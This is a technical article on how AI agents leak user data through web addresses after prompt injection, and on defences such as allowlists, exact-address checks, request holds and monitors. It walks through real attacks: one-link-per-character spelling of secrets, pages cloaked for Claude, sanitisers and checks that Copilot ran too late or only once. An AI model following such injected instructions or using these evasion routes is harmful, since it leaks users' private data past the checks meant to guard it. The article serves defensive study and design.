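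Allowlists can also save users work. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a restricted environment with network access off by default, permission requests fell by 84%. Users who see fewer requests may read the remaining ones more carefully.

Code can still contain mistakes, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two errors, both since fixed, in the program that enforced Claude Code's list of approved sites. But developers can fix such an error once for everyone and remove a bad entry from the list in minutes, which is easier than correcting a model's judgement.

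The advantage shrinks once a way to leak data through a popular site becomes public, because the next attacker does not have to search for it. PromptArmor published the Google Forms route on 12 January 2026. On 21 April it reported to OpenAI that the same route worked in Codex, an agent that by then could also sort a user's email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes an attack that leaked legal correspondence and financial plans without the user's approval. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. A company that approves a widely used site therefore has to watch for flaws that researchers find in other companies' products.

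## September 2025 to July 2026: assistants may not write their own addresses

Superhuman leaked emails through Google Forms, an approved service, because nobody checked what its assistant had written after the host name. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced rules that cover that part of the address too. In September 2025 Anthropic released a tool that let Claude fetch only addresses it had not written itself. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from loading an address automatically unless a web crawler had already found it in public. Both rules stop a model from writing a login code into an address, but the model can still choose between ready-made addresses. In July 2026 a researcher published a way to make Claude spell out a user's name through the links it chose.

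### From the site to the exact address

An allowlist permits addresses by site. The newer rules depend on whether the exact address could contain the user's data. OpenAI gives two reasons for the change. A trusted site may redirect the program to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces too many warnings.

An exact address is also much easier to judge than a site with many functions, because it is just a string of characters. If that string was public before the conversation began, nobody can have written the conversation's secrets into it.

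In the first section's example, `pictures.example/banner.png?code=493817`, the hostile email supplies everything up to the equals sign and the bank's email supplies the number. The model has read both parts, but the complete address appears in neither email and on no public page. A program can check this by comparing strings, without having to recognise 493817 as a secret, which is the hard part of inspecting a request. Disguising the number does not help the attacker, because the disguised version is also a new address.

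### Anthropic's web fetch rule

Anthropic's web fetch tool lets Claude read web pages and PDF files in programs that other developers build. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the 2025 test version, states that Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the developer's own program runs
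- the result of an earlier web search or web fetch

Claude's fetch tool cannot open an address Claude has made up, and it rejects any address longer than 250 characters. Anthropic warned that some risk remained, and advised developers worried about leaks to turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to safe domains.

Willison tried the rule in Claude's consumer app and found that Claude could not open an address it had built itself. He considered this the most protective part of the design because the common attacks work by telling the model to build and open such an address. He was less happy with the first item on the list, because many programs paste outside text, such as a stranger's email, into the same message as the user's question. The tool then treats every link in that text as one the user supplied.

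Tool results are also a loose category. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a later Chinese edition of the documentation, warns that they count as a source even when they repeat something Claude wrote. If Claude writes a short program that prints an address containing the login code, and the developer's computer runs it and returns the output, the address has appeared in a tool result and Claude may fetch it. The results of all the developer's own tools count by default, but developers can exclude such a tool with the `url_sources` setting.

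The later edition also describes a filter that blocks addresses that seem to contain a password or an API key, unless the credential appeared in the user's message or the developer's instructions. This helps against credential theft, but it again depends on recognising secrets, and the filter would probably not recognise a six-digit number in an address as a credential.

### ChatGPT opens links exactly as it finds them

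OpenAI first tried a simpler rule, after the security firm Radware showed in 2025 that a single email could make ChatGPT's research agent add data from a Gmail inbox to a web address and open it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the rule let ChatGPT open links exactly as given but forbade it to modify them.

*ZombieAgent* explains how Radware researcher Zvika Babo got past this restriction. The hostile email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Rehberger had used the same weakness against OpenAI's image check in 2023.

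Babo also solved a problem Rehberger had met with requests, which can arrive out of order. The improved version had separate addresses for each character position, so the outsider could sort the log afterwards. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version.

Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that, after the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat. OpenAI had already changed its image check in a similar way around August, so it seems to have applied the rule to different parts of ChatGPT at different times.

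### How OpenAI's public-address check works

OpenAI published its reasoning in January 2026, in a post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The check depends on a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. This is essential because if it collected addresses from chats, the check could approve an address containing someone's secret.

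When ChatGPT wants to load a page or an image, the check proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The program takes the complete address, including the path and the query.
2. If the user typed that address into the chat, the program accepts it for the rest of the session. This is Rehberger's understanding of the rule, in his account on Embrace The Red.
3. Otherwise the program looks for the same address in the crawler's index.
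4. If the index contains it, ChatGPT loads the page or image without asking.
5. If not, the program either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user and waits for a decision.

An address the user typed may well contain private data, but the user chose to send it. The exception is also hard to do without, since people often paste links to content that no crawler could have seen.

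Redirects defeat a site list when the program checks only the first site, but they are much less useful against an exact match. To send the login code through a forwarding service, the model would have to write the code into the service's address, and the index would not contain that address. An address in the index may still redirect, but the server chooses the next address after receiving a request with no secret written in it.

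The exception is a browser in which the user is signed in. The first site may then be able to identify the user and could put a name or account number into the next address. A program should therefore check every address in a chain of redirects, not just the first.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers pages and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research agent. According to OpenAI, most attacks of this kind fail earlier because the model refuses to cooperate. But the post includes an attack from 2025, disguised as a routine work email, that succeeded half the time in testing. Safe Url, which does not rely on the model's judgement, is meant for cases in which the model has been fooled.

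The drawback is that many harmless addresses are not public. An article published a minute ago may not be in the index yet. A parcel-tracking page or a shared document may have an address that only a few people know and that the crawler should never find. Search pages are also a problem, since their addresses often contain the search terms. In all these cases the user has to approve the request or do without the page.

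Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution, because an attacker can still assign a meaning to each of a set of public pages. He notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough to represent every letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands. He reports that OpenAI's paper also acknowledges the problem.

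A public address can reveal information about a user even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby and receives a link to `example.com/car_search/London`. A crawler might well have recorded that page already, but loading it still gives the car site a good idea of where the user lives, because ChatGPT chose the page for London.

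### How much a choice reveals

Information theory measures such a choice in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an assistant opens one of N permitted addresses, the outsider learns at most log₂ N bits, which is the number of times N must be halved to reach 1. That limit is one bit for two addresses and ten bits for 1,024.

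A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits of information. With 26 permitted links, each request reveals up to 4.7 bits, so five requests are enough to leak the code. If an attacker has published 65,536 pages in advance and the crawler has recorded them all, each request reveals 16 bits and two are enough.

The attacker needs only a thousand pages if the first request encodes the code's first three digits and the second encodes the last three.

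An address that the assistant writes freely can carry far more data. About 64 characters are safe to use anywhere in an address, so each character can hold six bits. A 2,000-character address can therefore carry about 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, roughly a page of text. The table compares the two kinds of leak.

| What the assistant may open | Most bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for 1,500 bytes |
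| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 10 links | 3.3 | 6 | About 3,600 |
| One of 26 links | 4.7 | 5 | About 2,550 |
| One of 36 blog pages | 5.2 | 4 | About 2,320 |
| One of 1,000 pages | 10.0 | 2 | About 1,200 |
| One of 65,536 pages | 16 | 2 | 750 |
| Any address of 2,000 characters | About 12,000 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows why these rules help. To steal a confidential contract, an attacker must get the model to open hundreds or thousands of pages in the right order, which gives a user or a monitoring program plenty of time to notice. Publishing more pages hardly helps the attacker, because each extra bit per request requires twice as many pages. The rules do much less for short secrets, because a login code, a salary or the answer to "is this company about to be sold?" fits into a handful of requests.

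Limiting the number of requests helps only if the limit is very low. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this, `max_uses`, but there is no limit by default. A limit of five still allows enough requests to leak the login code using 26 links. Even a limit of four would leave the outsider with only two or three possible codes to try.

Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from visiting the same full address twice in a session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no new request. Either would hamper an attacker who has one page per letter and needs the "l" page twice to send "hello". But Babo's separate addresses for each position avoid repeat visits. A six-digit code needs 60 addresses, ten for each position, and the assistant never opens one twice. Preventing repeat visits takes little effort and is worth doing, but it mainly forces the attacker to publish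 more pages.

Slow leaks also add up when hostile instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory, like those Rehberger described in 2024, keep working in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by barring ChatGPT from using its memory in chats that also used connected services such as Gmail, but Babo found that the block failed if ChatGPT read its memory before the connected service. The number of bits per request then matters less than how long the user goes without noticing the leak.

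### Claude spells out a name

Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, published in July 2026, relied on the last source in Anthropic's list, pages Claude had already fetched. According to Willison (2026), Claude could open links in those pages. A hostile website could therefore supply new permitted addresses for as long as Claude kept reading it. Anthropic's documentation had listed fetched pages as a source since 2025, so the attack was possible because of the rule as written, not because of an error in the code that enforced it.

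Paul's website gave Claude a pretext to look up the user in an alphabetical directory. Each page had links for the next letter, and Claude followed the one that matched what it remembered about the user from earlier conversations. The site received the user's name, home city and employer. It showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site in an ordinary browser would have seen nothing suspicious.

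The blog post *The Read-Only Lie*, from אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, estimates how much data got out. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request carried 4.75 bits. About 30 requests carried some 143 bits, which was enough to identify a person. That is about a tenth of what would fit into the 250 characters that Anthropic's tool allows, and far less than the 12,000 bits of a long address.

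According to the same post, Paul had never told Claude his home city, and Claude inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. A filter that compared outgoing requests with the user's stored data would probably have missed the leak, because the city was not in the data and each request added only one letter.

OpenAI's index would have stopped this form of the attack. Each address in Paul's series was one letter longer than the one before, so the last one contained the whole name. A crawler would have had to record every possible beginning of every name, and there are more than 200 trillion ten-character strings of letters and hyphens. But an attacker who used Babo's method would need only 270 pages, 27 for each of ten positions. The index still helps because it stops attackers from creating addresses during the attack, but they can prepare enough of them beforehand.

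Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, so it did not pay a reward. It then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches, which Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports.

### What the fix costs in browsing

An assistant that can't follow links has trouble reading anything that spans several web pages. Suppose a user gives Claude the contents page of a software manual and asks how to change a setting. Claude can see a link to the right chapter but cannot open it, so it has to find the chapter through web search or ask the user to paste in the address. The same problem arises with long discussions and catalogues split across pages, and with any page too obscure for the search engine to find.

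Search results remain a permitted source. An attacker could in principle fill the results for an unusual phrase with their own pages and have Claude choose among them. Each choice among ten such pages would reveal up to 3.3 bits. This is much harder than adding links to their own website, because the attacker has to get every page into the search engine and have Claude search for the right words.

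The fix seems to cover Claude's own apps but not every program that uses the tool. The later documentation still lists links from fetched pages as permitted by default. Developers can exclude them with `url_sources`, and probably should if their program handles private data. The default is reasonable for a program that only reads public manuals, since it has little to leak.

*The Read-Only Lie* proposes a compromise in which the assistant may follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. The manual would then work normally, with one confirmation for a new site. The defence can fail if the user unknowingly names a hostile site, perhaps that of a coffee shop a friend recommended.

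The post also suggests a detector for Paul's pattern, which would look for rapid requests to one site with each address one letter longer than the last. It would need few resources and would have caught this attack before Claude finished spelling the name. But it is so specific to this attack that an attacker could evade it by replacing the letters with names of coffees, making each address look like an ordinary menu page.

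### Labelling data by where it came from

A choice leaks data only if something private influenced it. A user who asks Claude to open the third chapter of a manual reveals an interest in that chapter but nothing from the mailbox. The address rules do not distinguish this request from one of Paul's, because they depend only on the address and not on why it was chosen. Two research systems from 2025 track what influenced each choice. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes one of them, CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a short program before it has seen any outside text. A second model reads the emails and web pages but cannot use tools. As the program runs, ordinary code labels each value with its source and permitted recipients. If a step would send something from the bank's email to `pictures.example`, the code refuses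 the step or asks the user.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and can hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Either system could let an assistant follow links freely until it reads something private, and apply strict limits after that. These restrictions can interfere with legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, a test of agents doing simulated office, banking and travel work, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, against 84% for an undefended system. Someone must also write the policies for which data may go where.

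Labels have to cover choices that depend on private data as well as copies of it. In Paul's attack Claude copied nothing into an address, so a system that labelled only copied text would have let every request through. CaMeL has a stricter mode in which any step that depends on a private value counts as private, even if the value does not appear in it. This mode blocks more legitimate tasks, because much of what an assistant does with a mailbox depends on its contents. Information can still leak through signals such as how long a step takes or whether the program stops with an error.

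## January to June 2026: holding requests so that they can be inspected

Rules about addresses cannot determine whether some requests are safe. A parcel-tracking page may be harmless even though no crawler has visited it, and a permitted link may still reveal one letter of a name. A program can hold such requests until a person or another program has checked them. OpenAI described its version, Safe Url, in March 2026. Between January and June, researchers published three attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Each assistant had a check, but it ran too late, ran only once or skipped the message that needed checking.

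### What a hold makes possible

Suppose an assistant has just written the address `pictures.example/banner.png?code=493817`. While the program holds the request, it can read the whole address, search the conversation and find the same number in the bank's email. It can then log the match and cancel the request, so the outsider gets nothing. If the program finds the match after the request has left, it can only raise an alarm. The user might then get a new code from the bank in time, but a leaked salary or diagnosis can't be replaced.

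An ordinary text search suits this comparison because, unlike a language model, it can't follow instructions hidden in the email it searches. It can miss disguised text, though, because the program can undo common encodings before searching, but not every encoding an attacker could invent.

The check has to examine the request itself, because the answer on the screen may look normal. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens, using an assistant that ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download. In each run, the researchers put private data, such as a key to an online service, into the conversation and asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the data to a server that they controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared on the page (four places, including the title and the description that link previews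 use), whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the data was to be sent whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

Data leaked in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the paper's abstract gives about 0.89). In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's answer showed no sign of the leak, so checking only the answer would have missed them. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the researchers' server, so monitoring the network produced no false alarms.

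The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Lan and colleagues knew which server was the attacker's, whereas a real monitor has to classify every unfamiliar address. They also ran only 120 controls, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would still have had about a 30% chance of flagging none of them.

The high success rate is also a poor guide to how the leading assistants would perform. Lan and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the attacker, with the secret in plain view and almost no protective instructions. They suspected that stronger models might be more at risk because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Later results give that idea mixed support at best. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times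 each. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19% of the time without a reviewing program and 5.8% with one. Even if attacks rarely succeed, any assistant that makes requests on its own can leak data while giving a harmless-looking answer.

### Four checks and one login code

Lan and colleagues also tested several defences against the simplest version of their attack, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, all 30 runs leaked data. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced this to 20. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference, and doing both reduced it to 17. With any one of four checks on the outgoing address, no run leaked data.

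Those runs used a long key and an obviously hostile server. The same four checks would do much worse on the example address.

| Check on the address | What it blocks | Would it block `pictures.example/banner.png?code=493817`? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowlist | Any host outside a list of four | Yes |
| Suspicious addresses | Bare network addresses, endings such as `.xyz`, and paths with words such as "steal" | No |
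| Keywords | Words such as "password", "token" and "secret" | No, because the label is `code` |
| Randomness | Values of more than ten characters that look random | No |

The randomness check uses Shannon entropy, which here measures how varied a value's characters are, in bits per character. It blocks values that score above 4.0, which long keys usually do. The check skips the code 493817 because it is too short, and its six different digits would score only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A string of digits of any length can score at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because there are only ten different digits, so the check would let through every card number and phone number.

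The randomness result is also odd. With that check switched on, the model attempted no leaks in 30 runs, although it had attempted one in every run without a defence. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active. But the check, as they describe it, examines the finished address and adds nothing to the model's instructions, so it's hard to see how it could have changed what the model wrote. Since the check had nothing to block, the result doesn't show that it works.

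### Who checks, and how long it takes

The oldest kind of hold waits for a person to approve the request, as the "load images" button does in email. It lasts a few seconds if the user is at the screen and hours if the user has left an agent to work alone. A hold for an automatic check is usually much shorter, although asking a language model to reason about a request takes longer than looking up an address in an index.

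Anthropic combined a quick check and a slow one in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the user's project.
2. For everything else, including fetching a web page, a separate model gives a one-word verdict. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
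3. If the verdict is to block, the same model looks at the action again and reasons step by step.
4. If the second verdict is also to block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops Claude and turns to the user.

Most actions pass at the first or second step, so the slow check delays only a few. The checking model receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the pages and emails that Claude has read. An injected instruction therefore cannot reach the checking model directly, and Claude's explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. However, the checking model also cannot determine where a value came from, for example that 493817 appeared in the bank's email. A plain text search could supply that fact without exposing the model to the rest of the email.

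A program can also collect several requests and judge them as a batch. An attacker can weaken checks on individual requests by splitting data across several of them, because each may contain only a harmless-looking fragment. Batching delays the first request until the last one arrives, but it lets the program detect, for example, that ten images in one answer have addresses that differ by a single letter.

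Batching works for pictures in an answer but not for browsing. In Paul's attack on Claude, each page supplied the links for the next letter, so Claude could not have made the second request while the first was waiting. A program can instead hold each new request and judge it together with those it has already let through, but this stops the leak late. If the program needs five requests to recognise the pattern, a six-digit login code may already have leaked.

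| Kind of hold | Waiting time | Effect on an answer displayed word by word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person decides | Seconds to hours | Text can continue, with a gap for the picture |
| A program checks each request | Usually brief, longer if a model has to reason | Text continues and each picture appears a little late |
| A program judges a batch | Until the batch is complete, plus the check | Text continues and the pictures appear together |

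Chat programs display answers word by word because people dislike waiting for a complete one. An answer might take 20 seconds to write, with an image address complete after five. If the program checks the whole answer before displaying any of it, the user looks at an empty screen for 20 seconds. If it displays everything as it arrives and checks it only at the end, the image request is sent 15 seconds before the check. It is more sensible to display the text as it arrives and hold only the image. If the check takes half a second, the user reads without interruption and sees the image half a second late.

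### Safe Url

Safe Url, the mechanism behind OpenAI's public-address check, looks for requests that would send a third party information the assistant learned in the conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT may then show the user that information and ask for confirmation, or block the request and tell the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says such cases are rare.

Blocking suits a request for a news article, because another article can often replace it. A parcel-tracking page has no substitute, so the user has to decide whether to allow the request. Small programs inside ChatGPT run in a restricted environment that detects unexpected communication and, here too, prompts the user for consent.

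The link warning that OpenAI described in January displays the address and lets the user copy or open it. But an address can contain information that the user can't see, as the invisible characters in Rehberger's Copilot attack demonstrated. The confirmation that OpenAI described in March shows the information being sent, which gives the user a better basis for judging the request.

OpenAI chose to guard outgoing data because it doubts that filters can recognise incoming attacks. It notes that "AI firewalls", which try to classify incoming text as hostile or harmless, usually miss fully developed attacks. Detecting such an attack is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

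### A sanitiser that finished too late

The security firm Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on the search function in Microsoft 365 Copilot for companies, on 15 June 2026. During the attack, a check ran, but no request waited for it. A link to Microsoft's own site could contain a search query, which Copilot also treated as an instruction (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026). When an employee clicked such a link, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an email's subject line into an image address. The subject line is often enough for an attacker, since many services put the login code there.

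Microsoft had a sanitiser that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the answer. Until then, the page displayed the unfinished answer as ordinary HTML, and the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared. Copilot's Content Security Policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose server then fetched the outsider's address. The sanitiser replaced the image a moment later, so the answer on the screen looked clean.

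The attack needed one click on a link, so it was not zero-click, but the victim did not have to approve the image request. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Varonis advises developers to sanitise each piece of an answer as the program displays it.

### A check on the first request only

Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack, worked on the consumer version of Copilot and also began with one click on a link that contained an instruction. Copilot inspected web requests before sending them and could remove private data from the address. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers asked Copilot to fetch the same address, which contained a secret phrase, twice. Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it intact in the second.

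Varonis thinks Microsoft probably checked only the first request to save time. Reusing an earlier decision is reasonable if the new request is identical to the one that passed. But these requests differed, because the first no longer contained the secret and the second still did. Comparing the two addresses would have shown the difference and taken almost no time.

After the first leak, the outsider's server could reply with further instructions based on the data it had just received. For example, Copilot might send the user's location and then receive a request for a summary of the last conversation. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that this continued after the user had closed the chat. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 14 January. Varonis recommends that safeguards apply to repeated and follow-up requests as well as the first.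 A hold does this if it is placed at the point where every request leaves.

### A message to oneself

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, had a flaw unrelated to the one in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Microsoft's documentation stated that the agent asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But the agent sent messages to its own user without asking, and users could not change this. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how this exception let files out.

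The user first gives the agent a "skill" found online, which is a file of instructions for a particular task. Five of its 81 lines are malicious. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, the agent collects download links for recent documents. Anyone who has one of these links can download the file without a password. The agent then sends the user a Teams message with remote images whose addresses contain the links. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker.

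The exception was unsafe because Teams could send data to someone else when it displayed the message, and the agent's check covered only the message's recipient. It must have looked safe because users may already read everything the agent can put in a message to them. PromptArmor also found that Cowork never showed the content of the message, even when the user opened the record of that step.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the same text worked on Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork used. It is not quite zero-click, because the victim had to open the message. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, drew attention to the attack on 26 May and called preventing exfiltration the biggest challenge in designing agents. The risk is greater with scheduled tasks, which the agent repeats unattended.

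PromptArmor advises companies to restrict what the agent can read and to block file downloads where they can. With downloads blocked, employees can view those files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Barring remote images from the agent's messages would inconvenience users far less, because a summary of someone's week rarely needs a picture from an outside server.

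### Why most alarms are false

A system that holds requests for inspection must decide which ones are suspicious, and attacks are so rare that even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. For example, if a company's assistants made 10,000 requests a day and one was malicious, a check that detected 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would flag about 100 harmless requests a day.

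- False alarms: 1% of 9,999, or about 100 a day.
- Real alarms: 95% of 1, or 0.95 a day.
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 out of about 101, or a little under 1%.

About one alarm in a hundred is real. An employee who accounts for 100 of those requests a day would see about one alarm a day. If attacks were spread evenly, a real alarm would appear about every 105 days, after the employee had dismissed more than a hundred false ones.

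A similar calculation is possible for a real check, the one in Claude Code, because Anthropic has published its error rates. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own employees and missed 1.8% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Adding the slower second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but increased missed attacks to 5.7%. The table applies both pairs of error rates to the invented company.

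| Check | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the malicious request | Real alarms among all alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented check | 100 | 95% | About 1 in 106 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 850 | 98.2% | About 1 in 870 |
| Both stages | 40 | 94.3% | About 1 in 43 |

The second stage removes 810 false alarms a day but misses about four more attacks in every hundred. That is probably worthwhile, since nobody reads 850 alarms a day carefully. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured programmers' actions, and real attackers would adapt to the check in ways that artificial attempts don't reflect.

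How disruptive an alarm is depends on who has to deal with it. After a false alarm in Claude Code, the agent usually needs only one more attempt to find another way to do the task. Anthropic considers this essential, because long tasks would be impossible if every false alarm ended them. But an agent under an attacker's control also gets more attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 14% after three attempts and 64% after 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a check that blocks one version of an attack will often block the next. Still, the limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in a session matter a good deal, and for data theft even 20 seems generous.

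A user may also find the new attempts unsettling. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes someone who refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another route, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set. "Try another way" is good advice if the user objected only to one website, but the agent has to drop that part of the task if the user objected to sending the data at all.

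### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests soon approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission requests. The high rate alone does not prove that they are careless, since most requests are harmless. In the invented company, a perfect reviewer who saw every request would approve 99.99% of them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused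 a command that the check had allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers also had little to lose because the files were not their own, and people probably take more care with their own mail. But they would have to refuse several times as many attacks as the testers did to match the check. If the invented company, which detects 95% of attacks, passed every alarm to employees who refused real attacks at the testers' rate, it would stop only about 13% of all attacks.

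Asking users for approval less often doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, payments and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action separately. Others first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

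The rules reduced the average number of questions from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with about 40% when participants judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study cannot show why people with rules were more lenient. It is evidence against the idea that asking fewer questions is enough to make people answer more carefully.

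Many users turn permission requests off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some time switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of them. Those users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Office software is starting to offer the same choice. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Copilot now asks before it changes anything in a connected service, but that a user can choose "Always allow".

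*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews ways to ask users for approval less often. It finds that products either allow more actions without asking or rely on a restricted environment that someone has to set up correctly. It describes a third approach, asking only about risky actions, as the most promising, but says no product has adopted it. Safe Url seems to be a counterexample, because it asks only when a request would carry information from the conversation to an outsider.

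### What a dialogue has to show

A user who clicks "Allow" has agreed to an action only if the dialogue made clear what it was, and many dialogues do not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the request displayed a command but not its effect. A short command may look like routine installation but run a script that could do anything. A web request sends particular data to a particular recipient, so the dialogue has to identify both in words the user understands. A useful dialogue for the example address might contain the following.

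| What the user needs to know | What the dialogue could display |
| --- | --- |
| Which data would leave | "Your login code, 493817, from an email by your bank" |
| Who would receive it | "pictures.example, a site you have not mentioned" |
| What led to the request | "An email from an unknown sender" |
| What refusing would cost | "Your summary will appear without one picture" |

Almost anyone would refuse this request, even late in a long session. If shown only the bare address, the same person would have to notice six digits in a string of punctuation. The third row is the hardest to provide because the program must have tracked which text influenced the model, as FIDES and CaMeL do. Lan and colleagues also propose this tracking, partly because it still works when the data looks harmless.

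The explanation shown with a held request should come from ordinary code, not from the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a panel that shows the agent's reasoning for an action. That helps users catch the agent's mistakes, but in an attack the agent may repeat a reason that the attacker supplied. Lan and colleagues used hostile pages that presented the theft as a routine connection test, and they doubt that users could tell such a request from a real one. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its checking model for this reason, and a tired person is unlikely to be harder to persuade than that model.

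The guide also suggests a colour for each request, from green for actions that are easy to undo to red for those that are irreversible. This works for deleting files, because only some deletions can be undone. But sending data is always irreversible, so every web request would be red and the colour wouldn't distinguish one request from another. A colour based on how sensitive the data is would be more useful. The guide also suggests a "Modify" button, which suits web requests well because the user could remove `code=493817` and still load the picture.

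The guide recommends that the agent wait if nobody answers. This can hold up a night's work for an unattended agent, which tempts users to turn the questions off. They would be much less tempted if the agent continued with the parts of the task that do not depend on the request.

People may also judge a whole plan better than single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of permission requests. Some of the rejected plans surely reflect taste in software rather than concern about safety, but the rejections do show that users read the plans. Approving a plan protects data only if the program then enforces the plan. A plan to "summarise this week's email" doesn't include contacting `pictures.example`, so the program can refuse any request to that address without asking anyone.

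No dialogue about a single request would reveal a leak like the one Paul demonstrated. "Open the directory page for L?" looks harmless, and the address contains nothing private. The user would have to see the last dozen requests together to notice that they spell a name, and a program is better suited to that check.

Companies can measure whether employees properly check an agent's requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take to decide and how often they refuse. It also recommends planting wrong requests that look harmless, which the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve the planted requests, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

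## February to December 2026: cutting off network access, and the routes that remained

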